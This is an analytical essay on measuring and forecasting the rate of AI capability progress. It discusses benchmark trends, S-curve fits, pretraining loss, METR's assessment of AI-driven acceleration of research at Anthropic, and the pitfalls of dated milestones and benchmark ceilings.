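A steeper slope fits the released models poorly. A ratio of 1.86 would have added about 10 points over the five months after Mythos Preview, but the actual gain was less than half that. Anthropic could still have sped up if it is holding back its best models, but then the evidence for a steeper slope comes from models that outsiders cannot test freely.

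A larger model would explain more of the pattern. Mythos is a new tier above Opus, and a one-time increase in size should raise the level without changing the later rate. The size difference would also explain why Opus 4.7 and 4.8 stayed on the old trend. Opus 5 is harder to explain this way, unless Anthropic made that tier larger too or found a way to pass on the benefits of the bigger model. If size is the explanation, the next jump should come with the next increase in size, and each increase will cost more than the last.

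Anthropic attributes the gains to specific advances that human researchers made without much help from AI, but it has not published the details. A research advance could produce the same pattern as a larger model if the company used it first in Mythos and only later in Opus.

Anthropic may also have been catching up. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.1 points below Gemini 3 Pro on the public index. In June 2026, Fable 5 was 0.8 points above Gemini 3 Pro's score projected forward at the field's pace. Anthropic had therefore gained about 5 points on the field, close to the size of its AECI jump, although the two scales are not strictly comparable.

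A company may catch up through a larger model or a research advance. But if it closes the gap by adopting what its rivals already know, it can't keep improving faster than they do that way once it reaches the front. Anthropic would then improve at roughly the field's pace until it found something its rivals lacked, and they would soon start copying that too.

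## Whether technique families keep their rates

Developers copy each other's methods within months, so a fast pace might last longer in a method than in a company. The evidence is mixed. Reasoning models improved fairly steadily in mathematics and programming from late 2024 to spring 2026. Pretraining, the older method, barely improved OpenAI's base models for almost three years, and then the gains picked up sharply.

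### What counts as a reasoning model

The term "reasoning model" covers several changes that Epoch AI found arrived within a few months of each other. Developers used more reinforcement learning after pretraining and more inference compute (the computing power a model uses to answer), and models began to write out long chains of reasoning.

A forecaster would like to know whether reinforcement learning or longer answers produced most of the gains. A developer pays for reinforcement learning once, during training, but pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model. If longer answers produced most of the gains, the cost of each task will limit further progress, and if reinforcement learning did, the training budget will.

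The families also overlap. Every reasoning model starts as a pretrained base model, so better pretraining raises scores that people then credit to reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so it can belong to either family depending on a setting.

### One line for each family

In its April 2026 study of acceleration, Epoch AI used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from the questions in WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each. One was a single straight line, one was a line that could bend once, and five sped up smoothly, the most extreme of which reached infinity at a finite date. The eighth was a pair of separate lines:

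non-reasoning models: y = a₁ + b₁t

reasoning models: y = a₂ + b₂t

Here y is the level and t is the date. The pair allows a jump between the families and a different slope for each, but assumes a constant rate within each family.

Epoch AI compared the curves by fitting them to early data (up to June 2024 for the ECI) and predicting how later models would perform. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves and predicting again, until it ran out of data. The main score was the prediction error on models released within six months of each cutoff.

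The pair of lines did best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models had. This held whether Epoch AI kept only record-setting models or all the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also held when it used daily values to avoid mistaking frequent releases for fast progress.

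These results support a steady rate of progress within the reasoning family and a change of rate between families. However, Epoch AI drew the boundary between families after seeing what reasoning models could do. A forecaster in June 2024, three months before the first reasoning model came out, had no separate trend for them to extrapolate.

The study also provides little evidence on whether the older family slowed down. All the record-setting models after the handover were reasoning models, so the version that uses only records has no data on non-reasoning models after that point.

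Several of the accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, but over six months such a curve can be hard to tell from a straight line. If progress runs at 15 points a year and that rate rises by 3 points each year, the level after six months is less than 0.4 points above a straight line. After three years the gap is 13.5 points. Epoch AI's test can therefore show that progress sped up, but six months is too short to tell whether reasoning models are on a straight line or a curve.

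WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line fitting its data best and no sign of acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on WeirdML and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

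If the first explanation is right, the fast rate is specific to reasoning models on certain kinds of task. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The same rate may not hold in areas such as legal advice.

### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also split progress into two families, but they expect each to level off. In their February 2026 paper, a model released on date d has the time horizon

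h = γ₁ × b(d) × [1 + γ₂ × r(d)]

where b is the quality of base models, r is the quality of reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. For a model without reasoning, r is zero. Both b and r follow an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

b(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

r(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ₁d + θ₂)))

Each curve grows almost exponentially at first, has its midpoint, or inflection point, at one half, and then flattens. Ge and colleagues multiply the curves because they think reasoning needs a strong base model and makes that model much more useful. They prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints grows exponentially at first, that its proportional growth rate falls as each curve flattens, and that it levels off after the last one. On this view, METR's exponential trend comes from a series of technologies whose gains each flattened, and it will end if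 nobody finds another.

They fitted the model to METR's results for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The estimated midpoint was 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. A simpler version with a single S-curve put the midpoint at 6 June 2025, which had already passed when they fitted it.

The two-technology model fit the measured horizons with a root-mean-square error of about 14 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential and 5 for the single S-curve. As Ge and colleagues point out, the comparison is unfair. They scored every curve on the data used to fit it, and their model has six adjustable parameters for the horizon, while an exponential has two.

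Measuring errors in minutes also favours curves that match the newest models. A 20 per cent error is 24 minutes on a two-hour horizon but only one minute on a five-minute horizon, which is roughly GPT-4's on METR's older tasks. When the errors are squared, the first counts 576 times as much as the second. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, so the two errors would count equally.

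### The forecasts against later results

The single S-curve failed within months. It put the midpoint, where an S-curve reaches half its ceiling, in June 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes that November, after the midpoint, so the ceiling had to be below 640 minutes, or about 11 hours. By May 2026, METR was measuring horizons so long that it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

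The two-technology model is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Earlier results can't distinguish the two. Under the model, though, further gains in reasoning after its June midpoint can at most double the horizon, and base models should have little left to add by then.

In the three months after Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the ECI record rose from 162.5 to 167. Epoch AI roughly equates 5 points with a doubling of the time horizon, so this rise would make the horizon 1.9 times as long. The frontier may therefore have achieved in one quarter nearly all the growth that the plateau model allowed. The conversion comes from much weaker AI models, so this is only early evidence against a plateau. Ge and colleagues say they aim to show that exponential forecasts are fragile.

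### Why early data fit both curves

Kwa and colleagues had also fitted an S-curve to METR's data, and they put its midpoint far in the future. Two groups can reach such different answers because an S-curve and an exponential are nearly identical at the start. For an S-curve with ceiling K,

S-curve ÷ exponential = 1 − h/K

where h is the level on the S-curve and the exponential is the one it follows at first. At 5 per cent of its ceiling, the S-curve is only 5 per cent below the exponential. It falls to half the exponential only at its midpoint.

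METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from about half the central estimate to just over twice it. With errors that large, a forecaster can't detect a slowdown from one model's result until the technique is about halfway to its ceiling. Results from more models help, but the forecaster also has to estimate the exponential from the same data, and a slightly slower exponential will account for much of the early slowdown.

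The ceiling is even harder to estimate. Suppose one technique's time horizon will level off at 10 hours and another's at 100. When both have reached one hour, the first is 10 per cent below its exponential trend and the second is 1 per cent below. Measurement error easily hides that difference. If horizons initially double every four months, the second technique reaches half its ceiling 13 months after the first.

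### Growth from a low base

A more specific reason to expect a slowdown is that reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of the training budget, so developers could at first scale it up cheaply. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 that they had scaled it up about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would cost about a million times as much, which no developer can afford.

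Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the training budget, it can grow only about as fast as that budget. How much this slows progress depends on how fast reinforcement learning was growing before. If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning brings the same gain, and training budgets grow fivefold a year, then progress from reinforcement learning that had been growing tenfold a year would fall to 70 per cent of its earlier pace. If it had been growing a thousandfold a year, progress would fall to 23 per cent of its earlier pace.

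Some forecasters therefore expected the doubling time of METR's time horizons to return from three and a half months to seven at some point in 2026 or 2027. Two years at the faster pace would still leave horizons more than ten times as long as two years at the slower one, so the technique's gains would last even if growth returned to its earlier rate.

Defenders of the faster trend have replied that the recent gains come from more than higher spending on each answer. On METR's tasks, GPT-4o levels off at a horizon of around ten minutes however much text it writes, while GPT-5 gets past two hours. New abilities also quickly become cheaper. To reach the same high score on a coding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 needed about a fifth as many tokens as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had two months earlier, and each token cost at most 1.7 times as much.

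These are good answers to the claim that longer outputs explain everything, but not to the point about training budgets, because a model that uses few tokens can still have been very expensive to train. The better reply to that point is that other methods can take over. Developers were building much larger data centres, and some commenters expected pretraining to become important again once those centres opened.

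The frontier as a whole showed no slowdown up to September 2026, with the ECI still rising by about 14 points a year. But pretraining had sped up in the meantime, which could have hidden a slowdown in reinforcement learning.

### Pretraining stalls and restarts

Benchmark scores mix the two families together. A better measure of pretraining alone became available in November 2026, when OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its base models since GPT-3.5. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Take a text that the model has not seen, note the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

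log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a later model about 0.76 on a test set from the company's own code, where lower scores are better. These scores correspond to a rise in the typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the right token, from 37 to 40 and then 47 per cent.

In work for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to log-perplexity over time (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). In their fit, log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

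The sevenfold ratio exaggerates how unusual 2026 was. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in a year at most, so the 2026 rate is at most about twice the rate then. The slow slope averages this early drop with a long flat stretch. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, found little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and dated the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3. The series looks more like the sudden improvements and long waits seen in other technologies than like two steady rates.

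OpenAI could already build a better base model during the flat stretch. GPT-4.5, a much larger model from February 2025, scored about the same as GPT-5.5 did more than a year later, but OpenAI then went back to smaller models. The flat stretch therefore does not confirm the two-technology model's implication that base models had levelled off.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gave two reasons in 2025 why pretraining runs might not keep growing at their earlier rate. Researchers had found more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance, and chips were scarce. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of that year. A pretraining run as large as earlier GPT models had led people to expect would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more. Josh You thought it would have been irresponsible to tie up about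 half the company's chips for three months when it also needed chips for customers and experiments. Researchers at Epoch AI expected larger pretraining runs to return with GPT-6.

A technique family can slow down because its developers have found something better to spend money on, and speed up when there is budget for it. OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation. Without knowing how much computing power went into each model, outsiders can't tell whether gains came from better methods or bigger training runs. For this reason, Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute.

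The measure has other weaknesses. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the published scores may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer produced 5 per cent fewer tokens, each token would carry more information, and an equally good model would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. Scores could then stay flat across the change even if the models had improved. thezvi also reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI concedes the test set is small.

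Microsoft's MAI-2 base model scored 0.819 on the same test with the same tokenizer, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This makes an error specific to OpenAI's models less likely, though a flaw in the test set could still affect both companies' scores.

No one knows the lowest possible score either, since some of the code is impossible to predict. If the floor were 0.6, the fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable loss, while a fall of the same size from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half. Equal drops in log-perplexity may therefore reflect increasingly large gains in ability, and a family could seem to slow down near the floor while its models kept improving quickly.

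The ECI did not rise faster when pretraining sped up in 2026. Perhaps gains from reinforcement learning were shrinking at the same time, as expected from the low-base argument, and the two changes cancelled out. Or better predictions of OpenAI's code may add little to benchmark scores. The published data can't distinguish these explanations, but they do show that the frontier can advance steadily even when the pace of the methods behind it changes a lot.

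### A few discoveries behind a long trend

Developers also need less computing power than before to reach a given result in pretraining. Ho and other researchers estimated in 2024 that this efficiency had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. A gain that large over 11 years seems to have come from hundreds of small improvements arriving at a steady rate.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace where gains in training efficiency came from. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much computing power each one saved. Most improvements saved less than half. Together, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the type of network that was standard before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times, so the improvements partly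 overlapped.

The missing gains seem to come from changes that help more as models grow. The largest was the switch from LSTMs to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the transformer brought an efficiency gain of about 77-fold for the training runs of 2017, and that for the much larger runs of 2023 even an early version would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. A better way to divide computing power between model size and training data contributed a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could reconstruct.

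These figures extrapolate far beyond the experiments, whose largest models had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's size. A small error in the estimate of how quickly the transformer's advantage grows would therefore change the result a great deal. The reconstruction also falls short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5. Better data or many small, untested improvements may explain some of that gap.

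If the account is roughly right, one discovery can produce years of steady measured progress. The computing power used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this growth increases the advantage of modern transformers over LSTMs by about 63 per cent a year, which means the advantage rises roughly with the cube root of computing power. It can keep rising without any new invention as long as developers keep building larger models, and companies with the largest training budgets gain the most.

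A technique's early results can badly understate its later value. In small experiments, the transformer looks like a useful improvement, comparable to several others combined, and its full advantage appears only in large training runs. A forecaster who ranked new techniques by their first gains could easily miss the one that would later matter most.

The measured rate depends on the design used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that use mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each token. These models become 63 per cent more efficient every year compared with LSTMs, but they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the rate of progress by that comparison is zero.

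## Whether progress speeds up further progress

The transformer's growing advantage depended on companies buying more computing power. AI systems that write code and run experiments could also speed up research. In November 2026, METR published evidence that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, and judged that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The evidence for a faster pace is fairly good, but it doesn't show that the pace will keep rising.

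### How feedback would change the rate

A simple model of research makes the growth rate of capability depend on effort and on how hard new ideas are to find:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is capability, on a scale where steady progress multiplies it by the same factor each year. R is research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only 1.5 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as capability grows. At β = 0.5, each doubling of capability cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent if effort stays the same.

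If AI does more and more of the research, effort may grow in step with capability. Replacing R with A gives

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate therefore rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, one doubling of capability multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or 1.07. With β = 0.8, it multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, so progress slows even though AI has doubled the research effort.

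When λ exceeds β, the model predicts a rising rate, which is a stronger claim than predicting that a fast rate will last. The ECI works roughly like a logarithm of A, so its trend would curve upwards, though the curve can be very gentle. If the growth rate is multiplied by 1.07 each time capability doubles, capability has to double about ten times before the growth rate doubles.

### What larger budgets would produce

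Research also speeds up when a company spends more on it. Suppose, in the same model, that AI contributes nothing to the research but effort grows at a steady rate because the budget does. The growth rate of capability then settles at λ/β times the growth rate of effort. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, effort that doubles every year produces three doublings of capability every four years. If effort starts to quadruple every year, progress gradually rises to six doublings every four years and stays there. If effort stops growing, a developer that had been making three doublings every four years slows to half that pace in about two and a half years.

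If budgets drive the rate of AI progress, it rises and falls with the growth of spending, whereas if progress speeds up further progress, the rate keeps rising even when spending grows no faster than before. Outsiders can rarely tell which is happening because companies don't publish enough about their staff and computing power. The two causes also overlap, since AI agents run on expensive chips and a company that uses more agents is spending more on research.

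### METR's study of Anthropic

METR saw much of this private data between 12 August and 29 October 2026. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, estimates of algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and records of spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 employees.

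Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR did not test the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic withheld a few pieces of information it considered too sensitive.

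Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The team reached these numbers by judgement rather than a single calculation, and some members disagreed. METR notes that a large acceleration would normally be surprising, because returns diminish and progress depends on computing power, so other inputs would probably have to grow a lot to produce one.

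The main evidence that METR could publish comes from the AECI. Since October 2025, scores have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers uncertainty in the models' scores but not the choice of models. Different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

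The ratio falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports this result. METR suggests that the main analysis may understate Anthropic's earlier scores, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

The Indian Express reports that of the three unreleased models behind the estimate, one finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that without these models, a reader could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change of pace.

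That jump would account for about half of the measured acceleration, since a ratio of 1.9 requires about 12 extra points in a year. The rest must have come from the later models, which make a lasting change of pace more plausible. However, two separate jumps within a few months could look much the same.

The ratio also doesn't show whether the pace was still rising in October 2026. A steady climb from the old pace to twice that pace over the year would have averaged 1.5 times the old pace. To average 1.9 times, Anthropic must either have sped up sharply near the start or climbed steadily to about 2.8 times its old pace by the end. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased again, which fits a continuing climb, but it mentions them only as a reason its estimate might be too low.

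### How much AI contributed

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, though it calls this substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, for example, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

The interviews suggest that AI may speed up progress by letting researchers try more experiments. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they tried far more with AI. But another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

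METR also thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* why METR still attributes most of the current pace to AI. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but none of these would explain why it has lasted so long.

This argument works well for a breakthrough whose gains soon run out, but less well for hiring, because new employees keep contributing after they arrive. If the pace has been roughly constant since October 2025, the argument also requires that AI's contribution happened to grow just as quickly as the other causes faded.

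So far, AI has mostly sped up research by assisting people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but was much worse at choosing goals. For research effort to keep growing in step with capability, AI would probably have to choose some of the goals too.

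Readers can't check the 80 per cent figure. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

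Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

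### How Anthropic's account changed

In April 2026, Anthropic credited the jump at Mythos Preview to human researchers. Staff it had surveyed reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that a gain of this size would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two.

METR's later findings are compatible with that estimate. If AI produced 80 per cent of a doubling, it still contributed less than a factor of two. METR also agrees that other causes were important in late 2025. The main change is that METR now considers AI the largest cause of the current pace, whereas Anthropic had treated AI's contribution in April as secondary.

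Reported productivity rose much faster than measured progress. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives a median twofold gain for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, before the fourfold figure for Mythos Preview. Staff later reported gains of about sixfold with Mythos 5 and about twelvefold in October with the best internal model. If research had sped up in proportion, Anthropic's pace would have risen sixfold between February and October, but the AECI shows no comparable increase.

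The surveys are also poor evidence of the size of the gains. The October figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji reactions. In May, METR (2026) criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR had earlier found that people struggle to estimate how much AI helps them. In the May review, METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that substantial acceleration could come before AI could fully automate research. METR reported something close to this in November.

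Some of the increase in the published acceleration figures comes from a change in which models were measured. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, as thezvi reports. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR then gave 1.9. METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The extra models are evidence about Anthropic's pace, but the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 doesn't mean that the pace rose by 12 per cent between the two publications.

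Anthropic's August risk report described the acceleration more cautiously in its public version than in its private one. The public version states that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also thought a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

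Anthropic has set a threshold at two years of progress in one year, by which point it plans to have stronger protection against theft of its models and closer monitoring of its own AI development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. An estimate that could reasonably be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 is too uncertain to show whether Anthropic has reached two.

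### Reasons to doubt strong feedback

Anthropic may have sped up for the same reason that OpenAI did a year earlier, a gain from large-scale reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's pace roughly doubled when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's pace then roughly doubled in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, which were not good enough at the time, so Anthropic's may not have come from them either.

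This is a serious objection because it explains the timing without AI speeding up research. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had extended thinking in February 2025, so Anthropic's delay must have been in making the method work at large scale. METR's finding about training compute also counts against the version of the objection in which Anthropic simply began to scale up its training faster. Better reinforcement learning methods could still explain the change, and the redacted data on algorithmic progress might help show whether they do.

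Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow. METR lists this as one reason it could be overestimating the acceleration. If the company's normal pace was a quarter higher than its measured pace before October 2025, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.5.

How much AI speeds up further progress depends on how useful it is in actual research, and gains on benchmarks may not fully carry over. The AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Naam cites OpenAI's internal research tasks, where progress was much slower than METR's chart would suggest. However, METR notes that AECI growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

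Computing power could limit how much AI speeds up its own progress, even if AI makes researchers much more productive. Todd argues that progress depends on other inputs besides labour, especially computing power, so it speeds up by less than labour productivity rises. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that Mythos Preview raised labour productivity about 1.6 times, not four.

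Waiting for computers can greatly limit how much research speeds up when people work faster. Suppose that half of the time between having an idea and getting a result is spent on people's work and half on waiting for computers. If people worked 12 times as fast, the whole process would take 54 per cent as long, so research would go 1.8 times as fast, and speeding up their work further could at most double the original pace.

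The limit is softer if researchers can save computing power by designing smaller or better experiments. In that case, the pace of research might rise with labour productivity raised to a fixed power. If staff really had become 12 times as productive and this had made progress 1.8 times as fast, the power would be about 0.24. Doubling the pace again would require a further 19-fold increase in productivity. In both examples, a large real gain from AI is followed by much smaller gains unless computing power also grows.

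METR did not find significant bottlenecks in algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it is not confident in this assessment, which changed several times as it received more detailed information. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human help, less than a year away. That would require the pace to keep rising, and METR's published data do not show whether it will.

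Anthropic's later models could help to answer this. The earlier trend was 13.6 AECI points a year, so a pace 1.9 times as fast is about 26 points a year. If that pace holds, Anthropic will gain about 13 points in six months and 26 in a year. If the pace rises steadily and doubles over the year, the gains will be about 16 and 39 points. The two cases differ by only about 3 points after six months, which measurement error could easily hide, but by 13 points after a year, which should be visible if the benchmarks are still hard enough. Even then, a forecaster would need to know how quickly Anthropic's staff and computing power had grown before attributing the extra progress to AI.

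## How forecasters turn milestones and benchmark histories into rates

Forecasters can seldom wait a year for better data, so they estimate rates from what developers and testers have already published. This data consists of dated milestones, such as the first time a model solved a certain kind of problem, and benchmark histories, which are the scores of successive models on the same test.

### What a milestone's date tells you

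A dated milestone is a stated capability and the date a system was first shown to have it. The capability may have existed for months by then, so this is only the latest date it could have arrived. Forecasters take the earliest date from the last comparable system that failed the same test. If nobody tested earlier systems, they have no earliest date to use.

These delays distort the intervals between milestones. If d₁ and d₂ are the delays between the arrival of two capabilities and their demonstrations, then

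measured interval = true interval + d₂ − d₁

Delays between when a capability arrives and when someone demonstrates it distort the measured rate of progress only if they differ between milestones. Suppose two capabilities arrived 12 months apart, and someone demonstrated the first after 8 months and the second after 2. The demonstrations are then 6 months apart, so progress looks twice as fast as it was.

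Release decisions cause some of the delay. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* points out that METR's chart covers only public models, not companies' best internal ones. CivAI also thinks OpenAI led the chart because it was willing to release models that take many minutes to answer, which Anthropic and Google rarely did. If either company had released such models more often, its measured level would have jumped without any new research.

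Vague dates can also change the estimated rate. CivAI gives a time horizon of 36 seconds for GPT-3.5, from 2022, and 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025, an increase of 8.1 doublings. The doubling time is 5.7 months if GPT-3.5 is dated to January 2022 and 4.3 months if it is dated to December 2022.

Testing can lag behind release. In a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people forecast AI progress for 2025. One question was about RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the final score came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better, but there were no results for them.

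Companies also choose what to report. Many respondents expected them not to report high scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, because these would attract scrutiny. This was one reason their forecasts were too low. Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so that milestone can never have a date.

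Milestones that nobody has reached yet have no date, but leaving them out makes progress look too fast. Suppose a forecaster follows four capabilities for four years, and three of them arrive, after one, two and three years. Those three took two years on average. If each capability had the same constant chance of arriving at any time, the best estimate of the average wait is the total time spent waiting for all four divided by the number of arrivals, which is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/3, or about 3.3 years.

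### Floors and ceilings

A benchmark history gives a score for each model, so it doesn't depend on when a model first passed a chosen threshold. But scores distinguish between models only when they fall between the test's floor and ceiling.

The floor isn't always zero, since guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options gives 25 per cent. A rise from 30 to 40 per cent on such a test is a gain of 0.44 in log-odds, or 1.25 if you first rescale the scores so that guessing counts as zero. Ignoring the floor therefore makes early progress look slow and creates a false acceleration later.

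Forecasters can easily overlook a benchmark's ceiling. Some people in the AI Digest survey forecast an average score on RE-Bench above the highest possible, which was about 1.82. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that all the models it had run had together solved 87 per cent of the problems, so a single model would have to solve about as many as all of them combined to score near 90 per cent.

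Time horizons can only be measured up to a practical limit, because longer tasks cost more to build and to time people on. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group, worried that METR would have largely given up measuring time horizons by 2027. Forecasters might then be unable to tell steady exponential growth from horizons shooting up towards infinity.

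### The steps of a trend forecast

A forecaster has to choose a scale, a set of models, a window of past data and a curve to fit, and then include the uncertainty in the forecast. Each choice can change the result by years.

On the time-horizon scale, the forecaster also has to choose a type of task and a success rate, because a forecast that AI will "do a year of work" by some date means little without them. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It expects the 90% horizon on these tasks to be more like hours or days.

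Forecasters next decide which models count as advances. In a recent edition of its index, Epoch AI puts Claude 3 Opus only 0.3 points above GPT-4. A forecaster who counts every new record would say that a rival passed GPT-4 in February 2024. One who requires a gain of at least 3 points would say this happened in June, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 130.

The rate a forecaster projects depends on which years of data they use. In December 2025, Kokotajlo ran his model with a plain exponential trend and his other settings unchanged, and it predicted full automation of coding in 2034. With the doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, it predicted 2030. The AI Futures Project suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a trend will last about as long as it already has. By that rule, the trend since 2019 would have been expected at the time to last until about 2032, but the faster trend since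 2024 only until about the end of 2027. The 2030 forecast therefore assumes that the recent pace will last longer than the rule suggests.

The choice of curve affects a forecast as much as the choice of window. Kokotajlo preferred a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last, and switching to a plain exponential made his forecast date five years later.

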